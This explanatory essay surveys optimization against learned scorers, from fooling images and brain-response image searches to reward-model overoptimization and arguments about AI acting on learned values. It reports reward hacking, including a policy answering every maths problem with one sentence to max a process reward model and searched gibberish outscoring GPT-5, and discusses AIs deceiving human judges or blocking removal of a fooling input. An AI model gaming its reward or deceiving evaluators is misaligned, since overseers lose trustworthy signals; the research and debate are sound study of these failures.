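In 2019, Ponce and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for images that made visual neurons in monkeys respond more, producing the images with a generative network. Scoring each image requires showing it to the animal and recording from its brain, which severely limits the number of steps. The generator also acts as a strong regularizer, so the results give little idea of whether a neuron would respond to static.

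Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo took the second approach in the same year. They fitted a model of neurons to the activations of a single network layer, used the model to optimize images, and drove neurons in V4, an area of the macaque's visual cortex, with those images (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025, *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*).

Shinkle and Lescroart extended this approach to people. They scanned volunteers watching movie clips with fMRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through blood flow, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They used the scans and clips to train a simple model to predict each voxel's response from about 78,000 activations of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. Then they started from noise and optimized an image for 2,500 steps to raise the predicted response, using random transformations and the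 Fourier method of Olah's group as regularizers.

Images for single voxels matched what neuroscientists already knew about each brain area. Images for voxels in V2, an early visual area, had high-contrast patches in the part of the picture those voxels respond to. Images for face areas contained eyes and mouths, and images for scene areas contained shapes like buildings and streets. This is some evidence that the images reflect the brain, since Inception V3 was the same for every voxel and only the fitted weights differed.

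The researchers then optimized images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In four of the five regions, the images made for that region produced a higher average response than the images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person, but only in the face region for the other. The researchers also made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. These images had a significant advantage in three regions.

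These results show that the search found images that suit one region better than another, including in people whose scans were not used in the search. But the study compared optimized images only with each other, not with photographs, so it does not show that any of them drove a region harder than an ordinary picture can. The search also ran for 2,500 steps on the model, and participants saw only the finished images. An unregularized search might have found static that the model scores highly but the brain does not respond to, but the researchers did not test this.

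### Small changes that alter what people see

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) searched for pictures that change what people report seeing. They trained ImageNet classifiers against changes of size 1, 3 or 10, then looked for changes of size up to 30 that would make a robust classifier relabel a photograph. They showed the altered photographs to people for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes that altered the classifier's label also altered people's judgments, whereas random changes of size 30 had no effect.

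A change of size 30, spread evenly, moves each pixel value by about 20 on the scale from 0 to 255. It is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, but about twelve times the change that Szegedy's group needed to make AlexNet label images as ostriches, so people are much harder to influence than AlexNet. Still, the experiment shows that a well-chosen, fairly small change can alter a person's judgment, and that a robust classifier matches human vision closely enough to guide the search for such a change.

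The result does not show that people can be fooled in the way AlexNet was, because a person who reports a dog after the search has added dog-like features to a photograph may be describing the picture correctly. To call the answer a mistake, researchers would need a better standard, such as the same person's judgment after looking for longer. The search also kept to a fixed distance from real photographs and optimized the pictures against a classifier instead of against people's answers. The result therefore leaves open whether a much longer search, scored by people's responses, would find pictures that people confidently name at first sight but that are meaningless on inspection.

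## The same search run against reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers run long searches for language model answers that people would rate highly. People are too slow to read every answer the search produces, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and search for answers with a high predicted rating. The reward model's weights stay fixed during the search, as a classifier's do in activation maximization.

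### From pairs of answers to a score

The human judgments usually come in pairs. A person reads a prompt x and two answers to it, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between the two scores predicts the choice:

p(y₁ is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Training adjusts the weights to raise the predicted probability of the choices people made. If two answers score 3 and 1, the model predicts an 88% chance that a person prefers the first.

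This formula is the softmax function with two classes, so a reward model is also a discriminative model. Only the difference between two scores matters.

There are two common ways to search for answers with a high score. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one that scores highest, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

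maximize the average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the trained model's answers. If the trained model always gives one answer that the starting model gave once in 1,000 tries, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9.

### How the true score rises and then falls

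*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first careful measurement of how this search affects the quality of answers. Asking people to rate answers at every stage would have been expensive, so the OpenAI researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

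The proxy score kept rising throughout, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R for the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The first term describes the early gain, and β determines how soon the search starts to do harm.

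Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. The KL divergence of this method is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers drawn per prompt:

| Answers drawn per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Drawing 22,000 answers would do no better than drawing six. Drawing 24 million would erase the entire gain, and drawing more would make the chosen answers worse than the starting model's. In general, the peak is at d = α/2β, with height α²/4β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

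Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting model.

The same curve appears in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Align­ment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a similar pattern in practice: the training reward keeps climbing while outside evaluations peak and then decline.

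The gold model is a stand-in for people, and an example from the 2022 paper shows that it can also be wrong. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's highest-scoring answer out of ten was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its highest-scoring answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Its highest-scoring answer out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the model that labelled its data, but Gao and colleagues point out that in practice the labels can also differ from what people want, which the experiment cannot measure.

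### Why it rises and why it falls

If the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, the best of n independent answers is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average for large n. The KL divergence of picking that answer is about log n, so the early gain grows in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence.

This assumes that the scorer always recognizes the best answer. A reward model makes errors, so a search for high scores also selects answers whose scores are too high. If the true scores have a variance of 1 and the errors are independent of them with a variance of 0.25, an answer that scores 3 above the average is on average only 2.4 better. Gao and colleagues show that with errors like these, the true score still rises whenever the reward model's score does, just more slowly. Such errors can therefore explain a smaller gain in the true score, but not a fall.

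The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good. The search then produces longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. Image classifiers fail in the same way when they give high confidence to images far from their training photographs. But a search for a fooling image often starts from noise, while a search against a reward model starts from a language model that writes fluent text, so a moderate search first goes through many good answers.

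### Larger reward models, more data and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that β falls smoothly as the reward model gets larger, so larger reward models withstand more optimization. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so β accounts for almost all of the improvement. In the invented example above, halving β to 0.125 would double both the distance to the peak and its height.

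More data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

The size of the language model mattered little, though the researchers tried only two sizes. The model with 6 billion weights gained less from the search than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

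How far to optimize for a given amount of data is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Optimization cannot reveal more about which answers are good than the comparisons contain, so a developer should let K grow in step with log M. Allowing more gains nothing and risks overoptimization.

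They tested how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. The gold model had 70 billion weights and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak score closely followed √log M. This fit was barely better than log M for the smallest proxy, but its advantage was clearer for the larger ones. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The experiments used no human judgments, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model instead of training one.

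In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the widely used KL penalty raised the proxy score a language model reached at a given distance from its starting point, but did not improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on that distance, so the penalty affected it in the same way as stopping training early. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs, though they caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

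### Gibberish that scores higher than GPT-5's answers

These searches all stayed fairly close to a language model's ordinary text. The nearest counterpart to fooling images comes from a search without that restriction. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to maximize a reward model's score, without a KL penalty and with a set-up that let the search reach text outside ordinary language. The search used only the reward model's scores, just as the evolutionary search against AlexNet used only the network's confidence.

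Their main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models judge answers. The table gives average scores for this model and a second one.

| Text scored | Top-ranked reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers written by GPT-5 | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish found by search, first version | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Gibberish found by search, second version | +43.78 | +14.81 |

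In the second version, all 800 responses scored higher on the top-ranked model than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The search produced repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages, which scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

If the pairwise formula applies to these scores, the average gap of 26.3 points between that gibberish and GPT-5's answers corresponds to predicted odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. A model that predicts people's choices well on ordinary pairs can thus give a probability near 1 to the wrong choice when a search has selected the text.

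Random tokens scored far below the reference answers, so a search was necessary to find gibberish that scores highly. The scrambled output that became the second version averaged −18.15 before training. Image classifiers also give plain noise much lower scores than noise that a search has altered.

Testing every possible input is feasible only for the shortest answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested every possible single-token answer on ten reward models. The gibberish responses could be much longer, up to 2,048 tokens. In the first version, they averaged about +7 when the researchers cut off the last eighth, but more than +30 at full length, so the score does not rise by a small fixed amount with each token.

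Zhang and colleagues judged for themselves that people would recognize the text as gibberish, as Nguyen's group had done with its images, and the published samples leave little doubt that they were right. But in ordinary training, developers score text that the language model itself writes, usually with a KL penalty, and a starting model almost never writes anything like these responses. The experiment therefore shows that the reward model gives some gibberish extremely high scores, but not whether ordinary training would ever lead a language model to write it.

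### Rewards for each step of reasoning

Ordinary training can also fail badly without producing gibberish. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. They trained a small language model on problems from a difficult high-school mathematics contest to maximize only a process reward model's score, and tracked how many of its answers were correct.

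With one reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. The researchers then had the solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average score on new problems from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the scores from a larger version of the same reward model by only 0.02 on average, so the drop is probably specific to the style that training had produced. The other 57% of the gain did not reflect correct reasoning either, since hardly any answers were right.

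With a second reward model, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The language model had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reward model detects mistakes and gives a solution the score of its worst step, so a solution with no mathematics, and therefore no mistakes, gets the maximum score.

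That reward model had looked like the safer one when Tiwari and colleagues searched directly for a short sequence of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The sequence they found raised the first model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, and worked nearly as well on flawed solutions to problems not used in the search. The same search failed against the second model and had little effect on a larger version of the first. Resistance to one search thus gives little assurance of resistance to another. AlexNet likewise resisted evolution on individual pixels much better than it resisted gradient ascent.

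The direct search used only eight solutions at a time, so its figures are rough. The mathematics problems were also far too hard for the small language model, so the search could improve little except the reward. A more capable language model on easier problems might have improved its accuracy along with its reward.

### Retraining reward models on their failures

Nguyen's group tried to defend classifiers by adding fooling images to the training set. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied the corresponding defence to reward models. They trained a language model to find answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. When the two disagreed in this way, the answer was usually bad.

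The search succeeded against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion weights. People judged the higher-scored answer to be worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model. These worse answers included repetitions of the prompt for one model and long texts with nonsense in the middle for another. Ordinary overoptimization, meaning training for three times as many steps as gave the best results, produced such pairs only 18% to 24% of the time. In a separate experiment with a gold model, the researchers noticed that overoptimized answers were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

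To defend a reward model, they added about 1,000 of the bad answers to its training data, each labelled as worse than an ordinary answer, and trained a new model from scratch. They then ran the search against the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

Language models could train against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before quality began to fall, but their best quality was only slightly higher. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the reward-model test, rose from 83.29% to 83.99%. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 bad answers made the results worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar to one another.

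Bukharin and colleagues' search fails after two rounds, but another search might still succeed. They acknowledge that theirs can miss an answer that fools both reward models. Such shared errors are plausible, because Nguyen's group found that different networks often give the same fooling image the same label.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports a benefit from adversarially training reward models. Language models trained against these reward models drifted less from their starting point, and another language model, acting as judge, preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase that preference further.

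Another approach, which takes less compute, is to edit a finished reward model. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one that exploits a known weakness, and found severe failures on some of the 13 types of exploit. It then used a small set of such pairs to find directions in the models' internal activations associated with the exploits, and removed the final layer's sensitivity to them. This made the models more robust without further training. However, the test used fixed pairs, so it does not measure what a new search against an edited model would find.

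Gao and colleagues considered another form of retraining, in which developers periodically collect new human judgments on the language model's current answers and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same each time and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by β · d · log k. With β = 0.25, d = 4 and four rounds, the gain would be about 1.4. The researchers did not test this prediction from the fitted formula, and it must fail once the rounds become very short. This retraining also requires people to judge answers in every round, whereas Bukharin's method labels the bad answers automatically.

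### Images and text side by side

| | Image classifiers | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Labels for photographs | Choices between two answers |
| Random input | Usually moderate confidence | Low score |
| Result of an unrestricted search | Static or abstract patterns with near-certain labels | Gibberish that scores higher than GPT-5's answers |
| Usual restriction on the search | Regularizer | KL penalty or early stopping |
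| What can still go wrong | Companion features, such as an arm on a dumbbell | Excessive length, formatting or style |
| Retraining on the failures found | New fooling images still worked after 15 MNIST networks; one round helped greatly on ImageNet | The same search failed after two rounds |

The KL penalty resembles one regularizer in particular, a learned model of natural images. With the penalty, the ideal result of training is a language model that gives each answer a probability proportional to

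π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Aouad and colleagues used this form as an idealized version of reinforcement learning. Its logarithm is log π₀(y|x) + r(x, y)/λ, apart from a constant. An image search that maximizes log p(x) + log p(y|x) has the same structure.

Suppose the starting model gives each token of a 2,048-token piece of gibberish a probability of one in 10,000. The whole text then has a probability of 1 in 10⁸¹⁹². With λ = 1, a score advantage of 26.3 multiplies that by about 10¹¹, which leaves it negligible. With λ = 0.001, the same advantage multiplies it by more than 10¹¹⁴⁰⁰, and the gibberish dominates the output. A penalty of λ = 0.0014 would be enough to prevent this.

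The penalty does much less to prevent fluent answers that are too long or written in a style the reward model overrates, because the starting model already gives them a reasonable probability. Similarly, a regularizer removes static from the picture of a dumbbell but not the weightlifter's arm. Both restrictions keep the search among natural-looking inputs, where the scorer's remaining errors are harder for people to notice than static or gibberish.

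## The argument from fooling images to AI systems with learned values

Gibberish that scores highly on a reward model does little harm, because someone can read it and throw it away. The same mistake would matter more if the model scored plans or outcomes and an AI system acted on whichever scored highest. Some writers on AI risk expect advanced systems to fail in this way. That worry predates fooling images, which look like a small, early example of the failure.

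### The smile recognizer

In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) recounts his exchange with Hibbard about the idea. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine could end up filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recognizer would be more accurate than people are and would certainly not mistake molecular smiley faces for smiles.

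Yudkowsky answers that labelled examples alone don't determine which rule a machine learns. Suppose the training set has three smiles labelled "yes", and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled "no". Years later the machine comes across galaxies, a nanofactory and a molecular smiley face. A rule that counts the smiley face as a smile and a rule that doesn't can both fit every label in the training set. Which one the machine has learned depends on its inductive bias, the way it chooses among rules that fit the data equally well.

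There are a great many such rules. A black-and-white picture of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. Each can be labeled a smile or not, which gives 2 to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible rules. Each new label eliminates half of the remaining rules, but a million labels still leave an enormous number. A learner with no inductive bias would need a label for every possible picture.

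Hibbard thought it was obvious that a molecular smiley face is not a smile. Yudkowsky thought it seemed obvious only because Hibbard knew what he wanted the machine to do. Someone sorting paintings would say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, although she is only paint. The right boundary between smiles and other things depends on why the pictures are being sorted, and the pictures don't include that information.

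Some cases are also new to the people who supply the labels. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody there was on life support and so the question could not have influenced any of the labels.

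The essay also objects that even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile might wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. In that case the recognizer works, but the designers have chosen the wrong thing to maximize. Fooling images are evidence only about a different problem, in which the recognizer gives high scores to things that are not smiles.

### Faces with noses

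In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is "fragile". If a designer lists everything people care about except boredom, the best future by that list might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that one could just as well call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet programs that learn to generate faces don't leave out the nose. Almost none of the faces on a website of generated portraits looked obviously wrong to her, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo.

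Grace compares an adult who writes down human values from memory and leaves out boredom to a child who draws a face from memory and leaves out the nose. Machine learning doesn't work from memory in this way. She thought an AI that learned her values as well as current systems learn faces might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". This reply became the centre of the dispute. He later explained that AI systems can work out what a face is, but the image they would pick as the most facelike is not much like a human face. He added that this was one of many objections.

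Commenters disagreed about whether the reply was relevant. The portraits came from a GAN, which trains a generator together with a discriminator, a network that scores how real the pictures look. To make a portrait, the website draws some random numbers and runs the generator once, without using the discriminator. One commenter took "the faciest possible thing" to mean the most probable point in the generator's input space, where all the random numbers are zero. That point produced an ordinary face.

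Others replied that Soares instead meant holding the discriminator fixed and searching for the picture it scores highest. One of them predicted that the result would look at least as inhuman as a DeepDream picture, but had not tried it. A third group agreed that such a search would give horrible images, and asked why it mattered, since nobody who wants a face makes one that way. Diffusion models, which had largely replaced GANs for this purpose, don't maximize a face score either.

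Soares was probably right about the search he described. CLIP can score an unrecognizable image as a better match for the title of the *Mona Lisa* than the painting itself, and ordinary classifiers label static with near certainty. Searches using robust classifiers do produce recognizable pictures, but those searches start near the right colours and stop after a limited distance. Grace was also right, because she had claimed only that learned models don't omit important parts of a face. The two claims are compatible because a system can learn that faces have noses and still contain a scorer that ranks static above every face.

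People still disagree about whether an AI acting on learned values would work like a face generator or like a search for the most facelike image. One commenter illustrated the difference with essays. The most probable essay under a language model might be a single word, or one word repeated, which nobody wants. Getting a very good essay requires a reliable way to tell good essays from bad ones, and being able to write typical essays doesn't provide one.

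### Four premises

Soares's one-line reply compresses a longer argument, which can be written out as four premises:

1. A learned evaluator matches the concept its trainers intended only near its training data.
2. A strong enough search finds inputs where the score and the concept come apart.
3. An AI that acts on learned values would run such a search.
4. The outcome it found would be bad, and not merely odd.

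Fooling images are direct evidence for the first two, though only for image classifiers and similar models. They provide much less evidence about what an AI would do with its evaluator, or how much harm its mistakes would do.

### How much the evaluator has learned

Yudkowsky's count of possible rules supports the first premise less than it seems to. By the same reasoning, the 1.3 million labels that AlexNet learned from leave almost everything undetermined, including the label of the next ordinary photograph. Yet AlexNet labels 57.4% of new photographs correctly, while random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Its inductive bias determines most of what the labels do not, and for photographs the result is usually correct. The count therefore shows that the labels alone do not determine the concept, but not that a network will learn a strange one.

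A noise image labelled "robin" also doesn't show that the network has learned nothing about robins. CLIP gives its highest scores to noise, but Fort and Whitaker used it to generate images of volcanoes and flags by changing only how the search represents an image, so CLIP already knew what they look like. Geirhos's theorem implies that knowing where a function peaks gives us little information about its values elsewhere.

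Learning from examples has also gone further than Yudkowsky expected in 2008. He ridiculed the hope that a few labelled examples could produce an AI that does good, comparing it to programming a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero came close to doing that in 2017. It learned chess by playing against itself and training a network to predict the winner, and it used the network to guide its search for moves.

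AlphaZero's learned evaluator remains reliable under a good deal of search. But AlphaZero played its training games to the end, and the rules determined who had won, so the network received an exact correction each time its search went wrong. No comparable rules exist for human values. The nearest substitute in Bukharin's work was a second reward model, which might share the first one's errors.

So the first premise is defensible if it means that nothing guarantees a match far from the training data, but it is false for CLIP if it means that the evaluator has learned nothing that applies there.

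### Ironing out the errors, or avoiding them

The second premise would fail if training could remove the errors that a search exploits. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed about whether it could in a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in any learned boundary that a powerful intelligence could find and more computing power would not remove. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work.

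The evidence since then is mixed. Mądry's robust networks had to be considerably larger than ordinary ones, as Christiano's guess would suggest. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) notes that some small changes alter both a robust classifier's label and people's judgments, and treats this as a clue in Christiano's favour, but says it may be too early to tell. But even the best robust networks mislabel about a quarter of slightly altered pictures on CIFAR-10, a task with ten classes.

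Adversarial training is also hard to transfer to an AI that chooses among futures. One reader commented on the essay that the developer has to state what the attacker may change. A limit of 8/255 per pixel makes sense for pictures, but a superintelligent planner could change anything. The people who label the altered cases may also have blind spots.

The other approach is to keep the search away from the errors. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, proposes learning concepts that are simple and admit as few cases as possible. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is almost as simple and stays closer to the examples. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the most cautious rule, but it isn't simple and admits nothing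 new.

The article's practical example is an AI that has to make a safe burrito. If it looks for the simplest rule that separates burritos from other things, it has no reason to exclude poison. Its trainers can add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI may still accept one laced with ricin. A conservative rule would exclude both, as long as none of the positive examples were poisonous, and the trainers wouldn't have to think of every poison in advance. The AI should also prefer familiar methods, such as buying the ingredients and cooking them, to building a nanomachine that assembles burritos.

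A conservative concept of smiles might include only those on the faces of real people who feel pleasure. A conservative planner would produce them only by familiar means, which rules out molecular smiley faces and newly invented drugs, but the Arbital article acknowledges that it doesn't rule out heroin. The article doesn't present this approach as a solution, and warns that a powerful search would look for loopholes in the definition of "conservative". The most extreme case inside the permitted region could still be dangerous.

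Regularizers and the KL penalty have the same limit. A constraint to stay near known examples passes on whatever is wrong with those examples.

Constraints also limit how far optimization can go. With random crops and noise, Fel's method reaches less than half of the logit it could reach without them. This hardly matters for pictures, since nobody needs a picture with the highest possible logit. It matters more for plans, because people would want a very capable AI to do things that nobody has done before. One participant in the 2022 thread argued that generators can produce faces while staying near ordinary pictures because faces are ordinary pictures. He predicted, without offering an experiment, that if someone trained a diffusion model on every kind of picture except those with faces, and then used a classifier to steer it towards faces, the results would be nightmarish or very hard to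 get right. He thought most good futures would likewise look strange to us.

The reply in the same thread was that developers can retrain the generator on its own plans so that it gradually covers new ground, and retrain the scorer alongside it. People, after all, can plan things that have never happened. This is reasonable, but safety then depends on the scorer staying accurate as the plans change, which requires trustworthy labels for plans unlike any before them.

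### Sampling plans and maximizing over them

Grace doubts that useful AI systems have to be maximizers. Exact maximization is computationally intractable, so every real system falls short of it. She describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, continues to a thermostat that also controls the windows, and much further along reaches a system that would upgrade your house, fund research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A system made of a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north" could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it.

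She also thinks that customers would not want systems at the far end of the spectrum. If maximizers tend to do damage whenever someone specifies their goals slightly wrongly, customers have reason to prefer tamer systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. Soares answered that narrow systems that don't optimize can exist but won't matter. They disagree about which tasks need a strong search, and experiments on image classifiers cannot settle that.

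A more technical objection is that a planner could work like an image generator, sampling from the plans that are likely given a good outcome instead of searching for the plan with the highest score. A commenter who favoured this design said that its typical failure would be a highly realistic picture of the wrong thing, such as a corpse where someone had asked for a happy person, rather than a grotesque face, and that the remedy would be a better scorer.

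Whether sampling avoids the second premise depends on how selective it is. For example, suppose the quality of the plans an AI might think of follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores all of them correctly except for one in a billion. Those rare plans are harmful, and the evaluator scores them higher than any good plan.

| How the AI picks a plan | Chance of picking a harmful plan | Average quality of the pick otherwise |
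|---|---|---|
| One plan at random | 1 in a billion | 0 |
| Best of 1,000 plans | About 1 in a million | About 3.2 |
| Best of 10 billion plans | 99.995% | About 6.4 |

The evaluator is the same in every row, and almost no test would reveal a fault in it. The AI that compares a thousand plans gets about half the quality of the one that compares ten billion, but it nearly always avoids the harmful plans. An AI could instead sample at random from all the plans that the evaluator rates above a threshold, but this is safer than maximizing only if the threshold is modest. If the threshold is so high that only one good plan in ten billion passes, there are ten harmful plans for every good one that passes.

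Even a chance of one in a million may be too high. After a million such decisions, the chance that at least one was harmful is about 63%. With generated portraits that would hardly matter, since someone would notice the flaw and the developers would fix the program. In a discussion of Grace's essay, one critic argued that AI systems with real power differ from face generators in this important respect, because their first serious mistake might be impossible to undo. He added that not all typical human plans are safe to copy, since a person might well try to build a powerful maximizer.

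Another objection is that an agent would not search for flaws in its own values. Suppose a mother could take a pill that would make her believe her children are safe. She would refuse, because she judges the offer by what she wants now, which is for them to be safe. Similarly, an AI that cares about people would not be attracted to the plan "find something that fools my evaluator".

This is right about plans that the agent recognizes as self-deception, but it doesn't help with the harmful plan in the table, which the evaluator rates as excellent. The mother refuses the pill because she judges it accurately. An AI that compares ten billion plans can choose an overrated one without any desire to fool itself, just as best-of-n sampling can choose an overrated answer. The objection is stronger against the assumption that an AI chooses by applying one scorer to a huge list. If its choices come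 mostly from learned habits, as in Grace's house-tidying system, there may be no such search.

### What static would be in the physical world

An image search can freely return any arrangement of pixels, but an AI has to bring about its chosen outcome by acting in the world. For the AI, the counterpart of a noise image would depend on what the evaluator scores.

If the learned value function scores the view from a camera, the counterpart of a fooling image is a noise image that the AI could print and hold in front of the lens. The sheet itself would harm nobody, but the AI would no longer do its job and might have a reason to stop people from taking the sheet away. For this reason, Arbital recommends that the AI learn concepts about the causes of what it senses, since a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical on camera.

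Replacing the evaluator with people doesn't remove the difficulty. One commenter argued that optimizing for the approval of even an army of perfectly conscientious human judges would go wrong by default, because an AI can make things look good when they are not. He said this would be safe only if deceiving the judges were at least as hard as the task itself. People can almost always tell whether a picture shows a human face, but they are far worse at telling whether a complicated plan will have good results, or whether a diamond is still in its vault from a video feed alone.

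Alternatively, the evaluator might score the AI's own predictions. The highest-scoring prediction could then be a state that no action can produce, and a plan to reach it would fail. The advocate of sampling expected most such failures to be harmless, and failures caused by faulty predictions often will be. But the AI can still use up or break things while trying to reach an impossible state.

The molecular smiley face is the dangerous case because it can physically exist and takes very little material. Arbital notes that one can make many more tiny smiley faces than complete smiling people. A person contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If a molecular smiley face took 1,000 atoms and the evaluator counted it as one smile, the atoms in one person could make about 7 × 10²⁴ smiles, while the person could provide only one.

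That comparison depends on the evaluator adding up smiles. If it only checks for a smile somewhere, one tiny smiley face is enough, and the AI can stop there with an odd but harmless result. Most of the harm in the story therefore comes from combining a goal that can never be fully met with the power to keep pursuing it, and an image classifier has neither. Grace makes a related point about time. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time gathering resources.

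The idea that the things people value require many conditions at once gives some support to the claim that the result would be bad rather than merely odd. A classifier can label an image "starfish" with high confidence from a colour and an outline, without the rest of the animal. Similarly, a search that satisfied an evaluator's few strongest signs of a good future could leave everything else to chance, and most arrangements of matter contain no living people. It is unclear how far this applies to an evaluator that has learned as much about good lives as image generators have about faces.

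Grace questions whether an AI's values would have to match ours so exactly. People's values differ even after long reflection, so human values cover a range, and an AI whose values fell within it might be no worse a ruler than another human. She thinks the distance between the trained and the intended values, which she calls *d*, could be very small, since more data shrinks it.

Two people who debated her essay soon afterwards could not agree that a single number makes sense here. One suggested a definition. Let U be your values and V the AI's, and let x_U and x_V be the outcomes that each ranks highest. The distance is then

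D = U(x_U) − U(x_V)

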